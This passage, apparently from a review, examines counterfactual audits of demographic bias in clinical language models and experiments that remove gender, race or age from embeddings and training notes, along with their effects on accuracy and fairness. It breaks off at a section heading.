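Most of these differences are tiny. Predictions for women and men differ by at most 0.6 points, and the largest gap between any two genders or ethnicities is 1.6 points. Predictions differ far more between models. About one in ten patients died, and PubMedBERT overstated this average risk roughly threefold despite having the best AUROC.

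An edit can be harmful even if its average effect is small. If adding "transgender" raised the predicted risk by ten points for half of the patients and lowered it by ten for the rest, the average would not change. The averages also have no error bars, and the comparison used only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences that van Aken and colleagues attribute to pretraining could come from random variation in fine-tuning.

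Some patterns made medical sense. BioBERT predicted fewer urinary tract disorders for men, which fits the difference in anatomy. All the models used gender as one factor among many, and their deviations by gender were about a tenth as large as those in the training data. They only weakly reproduced the higher recorded rate of chronic heart disease in men.

Other patterns looked dangerous. Every model lowered the risk of death when a note described the patient as transgender, and PubMedBERT also lowered the probability of most diagnoses. The training data included seven transgender patients, who were probably mostly young, so a model may have learned to associate the word with youth. For an older transgender patient, the lower estimate could hide a serious risk. When a note mentioned that the patient was African American, CORe and, to a lesser extent, BioBERT lowered the probability of many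 diagnoses, which could lead doctors to overlook illness. PubMedBERT raised the probability of high blood pressure and drug abuse for these patients. The increase for high blood pressure fits a real difference in the US population, but the increase for drug abuse may partly reflect which patients doctors ask about drugs and what they write down.

### Edits that should change the prediction

Models of this kind are now outdated, and newer tests examine large language models. *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, all from 2024 or 2025, including Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and two medical models. It changed one item at a time in 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, which produced 166,731 altered versions. The models predicted death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care.

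About 85 percent of the edits changed a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, in a way that should have raised or lowered the predicted risk of death. For example, the risk should rise if a patient's heart rate goes from 89 to 120. On average, the models moved the risk in the right direction for 67.1 percent of these edits, compared with about half for guessing. On short templates that listed only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs, the figure was 87.9 percent. The share of edits that reversed the yes-or-no prediction was also higher on the templates, at 21.9 percent compared with 4.4 percent on the full notes. The weaker response to the full notes may be reasonable, because a single heart rate should count for less when a doctor's whole account of the patient is available.

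Even with vital signs, it is not always obvious which direction of change is worse. The team's scale treats a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 as normal and values further from that range, in either direction, as worse. Raising the invented patient's pressure from 98 to 130 would therefore count as a deterioration, but most doctors would worry more about 98 than 130 in a woman with heart disease and a history of high blood pressure. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that treating high and low values alike is a simplification.

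The demographic edits had no right answer, so the team measured only how far predictions moved. Age had the largest effect, with longer stays predicted for older patients. Changing sex or ethnicity had smaller effects on average but moved the prediction into a different length-of-stay group in up to 23 percent of cases. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White and Asian patients. Tagliabue and colleagues link this pattern to known disparities in care. The pattern could also be an accurate forecast of how long patients stay, or it could reflect neither, since the models were poor at this task. With full notes, they chose the correct length-of-stay group 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance among four equally common groups.

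Models can also be tested on whether they can find a change that justifies a different answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different answer correct. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model changed a young man with an inflamed bowel to a young woman, which did not change the correct answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek R1 Distill answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10 percent of its attempts, so a model can answer correctly without being able to identify the fact that the answer depends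 on. Language models graded the attempts, and no clinician checked them.

### Edits that should change nothing

Many of these tests count any systematic change in the model's output as a fault. Pain is a good subject for such a test because two patients with the same broken bone and the same behavior should get the same pain rating, whatever their race. Yet doctors often give Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than White patients.

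In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same disparity in 17 language models, some at several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. The models assessed six cases prepared by the researchers, and most also assessed 50 from an existing collection called Q-Pain. Each case appeared under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. The text either stated the identity or suggested it only through a name. The researchers compared the results for each of the other identities with those for a White man in the same case.

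None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men when its reasoning mode was on. This is strong evidence that these models do not rate the pain of minority patients lower when the case is short and the answer is a few fixed fields.

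The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. In the second part, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so other patients could not be offered one much more often. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White man got the high dose in 6 percent of one model's responses and 93 percent of another's.

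Such a test can easily miss bias if the case already contains the answer. In a pilot version, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of responses. Because a copied rating stays the same when the patient's characteristic changes, the models would have appeared fair without assessing pain.

Results in emergency triage are less reassuring. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) concluded that many prominent models favor certain groups when deciding who needs care first. Young and Matthews cite their own audit, in which swapping the patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. They also cite an audit that took patients' outcomes into account and found harmful changes in priority when a note mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it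 mentioned race, language or insurance.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to each exam question. Across six such combinations and six models, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3 percent) differed from the answer to the original question. The rates reported for individual models range from 16.0 percent for MedGemma 27B to 59.3 percent for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36 percent, so they must be based on a different way of counting changes from the overall figure.

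Writing a case in which sex makes no difference is harder than it seems. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases for this purpose across 44 specialties and asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses. At a medium randomness setting, the lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58 to 78 percent of cases. The researchers had checked that the first steps of diagnosis should be the same for both sexes. But patients who need the same tests can still have different chances of having each disease, and a small difference could change the fifth diagnosis on a list.

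*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in 2,000 medical questions, producing about 69,000 versions, and treated stable reasoning as the fair result. GPT-4.1's explanations mostly stayed similar, averaging about 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The cases where its reasoning shifted included some involving hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women) or a history of breast cancer. Men cannot have hirsutism by this definition, so a model that reasoned identically about "he" and "she" in the hirsutism cases would be making a mistake.

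### What a flip rate measures

Many of these studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after the edit. For a BERT-type classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same text, every flip comes from the edit. Large language models usually generate text with some randomness, so their answers can also change between runs on the same note.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. The agent is a language model that works through several steps, from triage to prescribing. Two runs on identical text disagreed about a given decision 8.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. *Beyond Accuracy* has no such baseline, so nobody can tell how much of its 20.3 percent came from race and sex.

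Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model predicts a 0.3 probability that a patient will be admitted to intensive care when the note contains the word "woman", and 0.4 when it contains "man" instead.

- Two runs on the woman's note disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time.
- Two runs on the man's note disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent of the time.
- One run on each note gives different answers 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46 percent of the time.

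The flip rate of 46 percent is only one percentage point above the average baseline of 45 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that, in general, this excess is the square of the difference in probability, here 0.1² = 0.01. Yet among 1,000 such patients, the model would send 100 fewer to intensive care if their notes said "woman". The problem is clearer from the direction of the flips, since only the man goes to intensive care in 28 percent of pairs and only the woman in 18 percent. A test that counts the two kinds of flip separately can detect this imbalance, but it will miss effects that run in opposite directions in different cases and cancel out.

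Models also change their answers in response to rewording that doesn't affect meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1 percent, and the difference between the two rates is well within chance. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style in treatment decisions, and only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. The method can detect bias, since it found clear gender bias in predicting occupations from online biographies.

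Even a flip rate free of noise would not distinguish bias from sound reasoning. The right response depends on the edit and on the rest of the case, as in these invented examples:

| Edit | Case | Medically expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | 30-year-old with fever and pain when urinating | Lower chance of a urinary infection |
| Age 40 to 72 | Pneumonia | Higher risk of death |
| White to Black | Broken thigh bone | Same pain rating |
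| Man to woman | Chest pain | Disputed, because records mix real risk with missed diagnoses |

A model that changed its answer in 10 percent of cases would get the same score in all three rows, although those changes could be correct in the first two and would be bias in the third. A flip rate of zero can also be a bad sign. When predicting death, BioBERT barely reacted to age, one of the most important risk factors, so it would have done very well on a test that rewarded stability.

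A low rate of changed predictions can also mean that a model predicts the same outcome for nearly every patient. On *DeVisE*'s short templates, GPT-OSS-120B changed its prediction of whether a patient would die after only 1.6 percent of vital-sign edits, the lowest rate of the eight models. Its predictions were correct for 93 percent of patients, the same share that survived, and its other scores match those of a rule that predicts survival for everyone.

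Bellibatlu and colleagues write down in advance, for each characteristic and each decision, which direction of change a clinician could defend. Yang and colleagues test only whether a model is unusually sensitive to a characteristic, without judging whether a clinician could defend the change.

### An edited word is not a different patient

If the invented patient had been a man, much more than one word of the note would differ. It would not mention a hysterectomy, and the heart attack might have come at another age or been diagnosed faster. Changing "72-year-old" to "40-year-old" makes the note contradict itself, because the patient stopped smoking at 50. A model's response to such a note may reflect the contradiction as much as the new age or sex.

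*Beyond Accuracy* contains an extreme case. The editing program assumed an age of 45 when an exam question did not begin with the patient's age in the expected form, so one edited question began with the statement that a "45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six versions of that question. The researchers call their method a stress test and do not present it as a clean measure of the effects of race and sex.

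The mere presence of a word can also affect a prediction. In van Aken and colleagues' results, mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death, and "White" lowered it at least as much as "Hispanic" or "Asian" in two of the three models, so part of the effect must come from mentioning ethnicity at all. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares a case that has no social information with copies that each add one phrase at the end, such as a statement that the patient needs an interpreter. Unless the auditors also test a neutral phrase, they cannot tell whether a change comes from the phrase's meaning or from adding any phrase. Needing an interpreter can also be medically relevant, because a doctor may get a less complete history.

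Names can have associations beyond the group they are meant to represent. In the pain audit, when only names identified the patients, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker, who got the lowest average rating of all 16 names. The other, Todd Walsh, got about the same ratings as everyone else. With only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of Greg Baker's name for a racial difference.

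Yang and colleagues describe such edits as compound treatments, because each one changes the wording along with the characteristic. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that swapping a word tests only whether the output depends on that word. A causal counterfactual would describe how the whole record, including symptoms, past treatment and the doctor's choice of words, would differ if the patient had belonged to another group.

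A model can pass this kind of test and still treat groups differently. If a debiasing method taught a model to ignore "woman" and "she", changing those words would no longer affect its predictions, but clues such as "hysterectomy" could keep its predictions for real women and men as far apart as before.

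## Experiments that remove a characteristic from embeddings

Embedding-level methods can also target clues such as "hysterectomy". Three teams have tested these methods on patient data from MIMIC-III. Adversarial training changed little, hard debiasing helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and INLP made predictions worse.

### Adversarial training on hospital notes

Zhang and colleagues wanted to produce a clinical BERT whose embeddings other developers could reuse without importing its biases. They started from SciBERT, a BERT pretrained on scientific text, which already had racial biases. They gave it a sentence in which a patient became violent and was sent somewhere, with the destination left blank. SciBERT filled in "hospital" if the patient was white and "prison" if the patient was Black.

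The team then continued pretraining SciBERT on MIMIC-III notes, and the resulting clinical model had more associations with gender. They measured how much mentioning a condition or treatment changed the probability that each model would fill a blank with a male or a female word. The change differed significantly between male and female words on two of eight topics for SciBERT and on seven for the clinical model.

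Hypertension is their example of an association worth removing. It is about equally common in men and women, yet after pretraining on the notes, a mention of it made male words more likely and female words less likely. Men do account for 55.8 percent of the patients whose discharge notes mention hypertension, but they make up about the same share of all patients. By diagnosis code, women in the data had it slightly more often, at 42.4 percent against 40.0 for men. (The paper labels these two columns the wrong way round, since only this order reproduces the overall rate of 41.1 percent.)

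For heart disease, by contrast, part of the gap between men and women is probably a real difference in risk. By the same codes, 38.0 percent of men and 25.8 percent of women had coronary artery disease or a related condition. An adversary that penalizes every trace of gender treats the two associations alike.

To debias one version of the model, the researchers added adversaries for gender during pretraining. They then froze both versions and trained classifiers on 57 tasks. One task was predicting death in hospital, and the other 56 were 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. The classifiers also received the patient's age and three scores for severity of illness, but not sex.

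| | Original | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a significant gap between men and women in true positive rate (recall) | 13 | 9 |
| Tasks with a significant gap in the share flagged (parity) | 25 | 25 |
| Tasks with a significant gap in true negative rate (specificity) | 20 | 20 |
| AUROC for predicting death | 0.867 | 0.860 |
| AUROC for recovering gender from the embeddings | 0.917 | 0.867 |

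The drop from 13 recall gaps to 9 is weak evidence of improvement. Among 57 tests at the usual 5 percent level, about three would be significant by chance, and only 6 of the original 13 gaps survived a correction for multiple testing. The count also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, since a gap can halve and remain significant, or shrink only slightly and lose significance.

Removing the characteristic hardly changed accuracy. Across 29 tasks (predicting death, plus the 28 tasks that used all the notes), AUROC fell on 16 and rose on 13, with an average change of less than 0.001. AUROC changed more on a few tasks when the classifier had only the first note. It fell from 0.668 to 0.597 for upper respiratory disease, which is rare in the data, and rose from 0.838 to 0.864 for stroke and related conditions.

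A new classifier could still recover most of the model's information about gender, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets, so the stable accuracy does not show that the model predicts equally well without that information.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that their adversary was too weak for a model as large as BERT, and they note that training an adversary of similar size is impractical. Another possible reason is that the adversary worked on BERT's last layer, while the classifiers used the last four.

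The method did no better with other characteristics. When the team applied it to language, the number of recall gaps between English speakers and other patients stayed at 7 and the number of parity gaps rose from 17 to 20. When they applied it to ethnicity, the number of tasks with a parity gap for Black patients rose from 18 to 24.

Zhang and colleagues also doubted the goal, because full success would impose demographic parity on every classifier later built on the embeddings. A model of coronary disease would have to flag men and women equally often despite the 12-point difference in recorded rates. An accurate model should therefore have some parity gaps, which makes the unchanged count of 25 hard to interpret. The team suggests moving the adversary to fine-tuning, when the outcome labels are available and developers can aim for a different criterion.

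### Hard debiasing of clinical word embeddings

The best evidence for debiasing comes from Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*. They used the method of Manzini and colleagues to remove gender or racial directions from BioWordVec, a set of static biomedical word embeddings. They defined gender with seven word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and race with 18 sets of words, such as "black", "caucasian", "asian" and "hispanics". Some sets included "white", so the edit also affected the medical senses of "black" and "white".

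One neural network made predictions from the notes, a second used 17 clinical measurements recorded over time, and an ensemble combined the two. The main tasks were to predict death using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care and to identify 25 groups of diagnoses using data from the whole stay.

The team compared debiased embeddings with equalized-odds post-processing, a method from Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model. It applies a separate, partly random decision rule to each group so that their true positive and false positive rates match. In the invented ward from earlier, the hospital could flag a random 56 percent of the older patients with a 60 percent risk. Among younger patients, it would flag everyone at 60 percent risk and a random 9 percent of those at 10 percent risk. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 45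 percent and a false positive rate of 13 percent. But the hospital would flag only about 20 of the 45 patients who die, compared with 30 before. It would also need to know each patient's group.

Debiasing the embeddings had opposite effects on the two main tasks:

| AUROC | Notes only, original | Notes only, debiased | Ensemble, original | Ensemble, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.841 | 0.790 | 0.886 | 0.870 |
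| Diagnoses (average) | 0.771 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.854 |

The effects on fairness also varied. For disorders of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol, debiased embeddings narrowed the differences between racial groups in both true positive and true negative rates. They also raised the AUROC above that of the ensemble with no fairness method at all. For death, with patients grouped by type of insurance, debiasing slightly widened the gap in true positive rates and narrowed the gap in true negative rates. (The team had no word list for insurance, so it used the embeddings debiased for race.)

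Post-processing usually reduced the gaps more, but it also lowered AUROC, severely for predictions of death. Part of that loss occurred because the version used in these comparisons started from yes-or-no predictions, which don't rank patients who receive the same answer. When post-processing started from risk scores instead, it reduced accuracy less but also improved fairness less.

These results contradict any claim that debiasing must make clinical predictions worse. A gain of 0.06 in average AUROC across 25 diagnoses is large, and part of it remained in the ensemble. But Chen and colleagues stressed that debiasing did not consistently improve fairness and accuracy together, and called debiased embeddings "not a panacea".

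The source of the gain is unclear, because removing a direction from an embedding adds no information about a patient's illness. Hard debiasing also rescales every embedding to a length of 1, which can change how well a small network trains. The paper has no comparison with embeddings that were rescaled but not debiased, so the two effects can't be separated. Its AUROCs also have no error bars, and at least one looks wrong. The reported AUROC for predicting a patient's deterioration from notes fell from 0.879 to 0.331 after debiasing, which is far worse than chance, even though another accuracy measure for the same model improved.

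The comparisons between groups are also imprecise. The test set for predicting death contained only 60 Asian patients. If they died at the average rate, there were about seven deaths among them, so detecting one more would have raised the group's true positive rate by about 14 points.

The drop in performance at predicting death is just as hard to explain. Neither word list included age, and sex hardly predicts death in these data. In the similar sample that Zhang and colleagues used, 12.9 percent of men and 13.6 percent of women died. Removing only the patient's sex should not have lowered the model's score from 0.841 to 0.790. The removal of race may have contributed, or damage to ordinary medical words, or chance variation in training.

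### INLP on a small medical BERT

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, expected that removing gender from embeddings would harm clinical predictions. They trained a small BERT with 128-dimensional embeddings on abstracts of clinical trials published from 2010 to 2018, then applied INLP to it.

To find the directions to remove, the team collected the names of the diseases and drugs in its prediction tasks. It ranked them by how close their embeddings were to "he" or "she" and took the 2,500 most masculine and 2,500 most feminine. Before INLP, a linear classifier told the two groups apart with an accuracy of 0.93. After 35 rounds, its accuracy on the test words was 0.37. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the lower score means that the pattern the classifier learned from the training words was reversed in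 the test words, not that INLP removed more than all the linear information.

INLP therefore targeted the masculine or feminine association of medical terms rather than the patient's sex. For a term such as "prostate cancer", that association is part of the meaning.

The team tested the embeddings by predicting how many days a patient would stay in hospital and whether a patient leaving intensive care would return unexpectedly or die within 30 days. For both tasks, the model received demographic features and the names of diagnoses rather than notes. For the second task, it also received the names of drugs.

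INLP made both predictions worse. For length of stay, the treated model had a larger error than a BERT never trained on medical text. For readmission, it did worse than the untreated medical BERT but better than the non-medical one.

### Missing gender or damaged meanings

Agmon and colleagues give two explanations for the losses. When they report the length-of-stay result, they suggest that the projections may have harmed the meanings stored in the embeddings. In their discussion, they conclude that removing gender is the wrong strategy because gender "contains valuable clinical information". If INLP damaged the meanings of medical terms, a gentler edit such as LEACE might avoid most of the loss. If the predictions depended on the gender information itself, any method that removed it would cause some loss.

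The demographic features favor the first explanation. The 2024 paper does not list them, but *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, by Agmon, Gillis and colleagues, used gender, age and ethnicity for an earlier version of the same two tasks. If the later study used the same three, the model received each patient's sex directly both before and after INLP, so it could not have been missing sex as a risk factor.

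INLP's 35 rounds also removed up to 35 of the 128 dimensions, more than a quarter. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can pick up task information along with the characteristic, so INLP probably removed some task information as well. The length-of-stay result fits this explanation too, since the treated model lost more performance than it had gained from all its medical training.

Supplying sex separately does not completely rule out the second explanation. The gender component of a disease's embedding describes the disease, and it can help to distinguish a complication of pregnancy, for example, from an unrelated condition with similar symptoms. Removing that component could therefore discard medical information tied to gender, even if the model knew every patient's sex. The paper reports no test that removed 35 random directions instead, which would have shown how much of the damage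 came from deleting so many dimensions.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against applying many rounds of INLP to small medical embeddings, but much weaker evidence that a model predicts worse without gender information.

### TeDi-BERT

Agmon and colleagues proposed an alternative, TeDi-BERT, that keeps gender information. For decades, clinical trials excluded or underrepresented women, so a model trained on reports of those trials learns less about how diseases and drugs affect women. Women's participation has since improved, so the team reasoned that making the embeddings of older trials more like those of newer ones could reduce the bias.

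TeDi-BERT also uses an adversary, but this one predicts an abstract's date instead of a person's gender. BERT turns each sentence of the abstract into an embedding, and the adversary predicts from these whether the abstract is from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. Training adjusts BERT to make the date harder to predict while BERT continues to learn by filling in hidden words. BERT could defeat the adversary by giving every abstract the same embedding, so training also penalizes it for moving too far from a frozen copy of an ordinary medical BERT.

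| | Women, medical BERT | Women, TeDi-BERT | Men, medical BERT | Men, TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in length of stay (days) | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.54 |
| AUROC for readmission | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

All four improvements were statistically significant but small; 0.06 days is less than an hour and a half. The readmission scores are low partly because the team left out most of the patient's record to isolate the effect of the embeddings. Another team's model, which used more features, had reached 0.79.

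On average, TeDi-BERT improved predictions equally for women and men, so the gap between them stayed at 0.02 days for length of stay and 0.02 in AUROC for readmission. These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that TeDi-BERT also reduced the gaps. The team did find especially large improvements in length-of-stay predictions for women from ethnic minorities.

The equal gains suggest that TeDi-BERT mostly brought the model's medical knowledge up to date. Trials from 2016 to 2018 differ from earlier ones in their drugs, methods and standards of care, as well as in how many women took part. Giving more weight to old abstracts made both predictions worse. This supports the view that newer research helped, but not that women's participation was the reason.

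The team's earlier method targeted gender more directly. It trained static embeddings and gave more weight to trials with more women, which raised women's AUROC for readmission from 0.67 to 0.69, level with men's. However, the same weighting did not work well for BERT in the 2024 study.

TeDi-BERT improved predictions for women even though the model could still use their sex, which shows that reducing bias does not always require hiding the characteristic. But it has no way to remove a prejudice that is as common in new research as in old.

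### Failure to remove bias and loss of information

The adversarial experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows poor transfer in the first sense, failure to remove bias, because most gaps remained. Most of the information about gender also remained, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether removing it leads to poor transfer in the second sense, loss of useful information.

INLP removed information from the small medical BERT, though probably not the information at issue in the argument about risk factors. It is unknown whether INLP removed any harmful bias, because the accuracy of 0.37 was measured only with a linear classifier on the names of diseases and drugs. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that a nonlinear network could still recover gender after 35 rounds of INLP.

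Chen and colleagues found that hard debiasing lowered accuracy and widened one of the two fairness gaps when predicting death, but for lipid disorders it failed on neither accuracy nor fairness. Hard debiasing is the mildest of the three methods, since it removes only a few directions. That may be why it did so little harm on the diagnosis tasks, but it cannot explain the loss of accuracy in predicting death.

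None of the three experiments tried to remove age, which is the most important case. Two of the models received age as a separate input, or probably did, and the third team's word lists did not cover it. Sex is a poor substitute for testing the argument on mortality because the death rates of men and women are so close (12.9 and 13.6 percent). Under parity, Zhao and Gordon's theorem requires the error rates of the two groups to add up to at least 0.007, compared with 0.12 for coronary disease. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a hospital removed age from a model that predicts death, which is where the medical objection is strongest.

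### Later tests on other data

Later experiments have used different data instead of repeating these three on newer language models. The closest is *Debias-CLR* (Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,200 heart failure patients at a Chicago hospital. The team used a clinical BERT to turn diagnoses and procedure reports into embeddings, and added separate embeddings for vital signs. They identified the half of the numbers in the embeddings that best predicted gender and used them to create altered versions of each patient's data. They then trained a network to give the original and altered versions similar embeddings, and trained a second network in the same way for ethnicity.

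A score related to WEAT measured how strongly gender was associated with types of heart disease. It fell from 0.8 to 0.3 for diagnoses and from 0.4 to 0.2 for procedures. For ethnicity and procedures, the score went from −1 to 0.3, so the association weakened and reversed direction. Predictions of length of stay did not become less accurate.

This is a second case in which debiasing did not reduce accuracy, but the result has two limitations. An association between sex and a type of heart disease can be a medical fact, so a lower score is not necessarily an improvement. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here because the model chose among only five ranges of length of stay, and always choosing two to seven days would have been right for 54 percent of stays.

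Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, but from embeddings of chest X-rays rather than text. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from the embeddings of two image models, then trained classifiers to detect disease. AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and by about 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

Removing these characteristics made the classifiers fairer to younger patients. Before LEACE, the BiomedCLIP classifier wrongly classified sick patients as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often in the under-40 group than in the largest age group. LEACE reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points. In patients of 80 and over, however, the BiomedCLIP classifier went from missing disease 2.7 points less often than in the largest group to missing it 3.5 points more often. The gap between Black and White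 patients narrowed with BiomedCLIP, but that change could be due to chance.

The removal was again incomplete. A small neural network could still recover sex from the edited RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before the edit. Askari and Golnari computed the LEACE edit from all patients, including those in the test set, because their aim was to study its effects, not to propose a method for hospitals.

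Age may also be less useful for classifying X-rays than for predicting death. Disease is often visible in an X-ray, and a classifier that relies on the patient's age instead can miss disease in young patients. When a model predicts death at admission, the outcome has not happened yet, and age may indicate the patient's chances of recovery better than anything else in the note.

The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the characteristic is related to the outcome. An approximate formula derived by He and colleagues predicts how much accuracy a linear classifier loses when LEACE removes a characteristic, using only statistics from the unedited embeddings. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the predictions tracked the measured losses. A hospital could use the same kind of calculation to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by removing age before it edited any embeddings,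 though nobody has yet checked the formula on clinical notes.

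## Experiments that change the training data

Developers can also change the records a model learns from instead of changing the embeddings. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) did this in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* by deleting words that occur much more often in notes about one sex than the other.

### Deleting gendered words from hospital notes

The method needs no list of gendered words. It ranks all words by frequency, once in the notes about women and once in the notes about men, and scores each word by how far apart its two ranks are. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two ranks, the score is, apart from a constant factor,

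|1/*r*₁^(1/3) − 1/*r*₂^(1/3)|^(3/4)

In MIMIC-III, "wife" is about the 246th most common word in men's notes and the 5,545th in women's, which gives a score of 0.18. "Coronary" is 349th in men's notes and 560th in women's, which gives 0.05. The formula gives more weight to common words, so a word with the same 211-place gap but ranked 5,000th and 5,211th would score less than a tenth as much as "coronary".

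The resulting list contains medical terms as well as pronouns and family words. Pronouns such as "she" and "he" score highest, and "husband" and "daughter" appear near the top alongside "hysterectomy" and "scrotal". In a version without pronouns, "prostate" ranks 5th, "hypothyroidism" 12th, "osteoporosis" 13th and "coronary" 18th. The method deletes words from the top of the list down, and its first step removes 268 words, which account for 10 percent of the total score. This step therefore removes medical terms such as "coronary" along with family words such as "husband".

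The ranking also differs from that of a model trained on general text. BERT's embeddings put "cervical" among the ten most gendered words, but in the notes it ranks 18,374th, because it often refers to the neck. Flomax, a drug for enlarged prostates, ranks 11th in the notes and 10,891st in BERT. A word list based on general language would miss proxies like Flomax.

The team measured how much gender information remained by training classifiers to predict the patient's gender and scoring them with the Matthews correlation coefficient. A classifier scores 1 if it is always right, 0 if it guesses or always chooses the more common answer, and −1 if it is always wrong. If the numbers of men and women are equal and the errors are split evenly between them, a score of 0.94 means that 97 percent of the answers are right.

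In a preliminary test on n2c2, a smaller collection of about 1,300 medical documents, the team deleted 20 hand-picked words such as "she", "Mr" and "gentleman". After one round of training, BERT's score for predicting gender fell from 0.94 to −0.06, so the deletions seemed to have removed the gender information. After ten rounds, the score was back at 0.88. The score for Clinical BERT, a version trained further on hospital notes, fell from 0.92 to 0.00 and then recovered to 0.56. Both models had needed more training to pick up the remaining clues to gender.

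On MIMIC-III, the ranked deletion worked better. Removing the first 268 words lowered the score for gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Removing more words changed the score little until the removed words made up nearly 80 percent of the total, when it reached 0. Longer training might have raised the score of 0.2, as it did on the smaller collection.

### Which diagnoses survived

Minot and colleagues then trained Clinical BERT to recognize each of the ten most common diagnoses from the shortened notes. For six of the ten, performance did not drop noticeably until the deleted words made up about 80 percent of the total. At 70 percent, the heaviest level in their direct comparison, most diagnoses had lost between 5 and 40 percent of their original score, while the score for gender had fallen much further. Urinary tract infection lost all its signal, though its score had started at only 0.23.

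A rough calculation suggests why. Women made up 61 percent of the patients with a urinary infection and 44 percent of all patients. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of patients with and without an infection, and 44 percent of those without one are women. A rule that predicts an infection for every woman and no man would score about 0.17, which is most of the score Clinical BERT achieved with the whole note. For coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), 65 percent of the patients were men. The corresponding rule, which predicts the disease for every man and no woman, would score only 0.09, compared with Clinical BERT's 0.67. Hiding patients' sex could therefore make predictions of urinary infection much worse while barely affecting predictions of atherosclerosis.

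Minot and colleagues also suspect that anatomy explains the result for urinary infections, but the classifier was so weak that it could have lost its signal for other reasons. They repeated the test on 123 more diagnoses with a simple word-count classifier, deleting words that accounted for half of the total score. Most diagnoses were little affected, and the losses barely correlated with the share of patients who were women. But a linear correlation would miss a pattern in which losses were largest for diseases found mostly in women and those found mostly in men.

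The experiment is evidence that these methods don't always transfer poorly, since moderate deletion hid much of the patients' gender and left most diagnoses recognizable. The results for urinary infections support the narrower claim that deletion does harm when sex is a large part of the evidence for a diagnosis.

Both conclusions apply more to recognizing diseases than to predicting them. The notes included discharge summaries, in which doctors usually name the diagnosis, so a classifier that lost "coronary" could still find "bypass" or "stent". Clinical BERT also took only the first 512 tokens of a note, so deleting words made room for later text that had been cut off, which may have offset some of the loss. The team did not try to remove age or to predict death. They measured success by whether a classifier could still identify the patient's gender, which does not show whether missed diagnoses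 became more evenly spread between men and women.

### Changing the mix of patients

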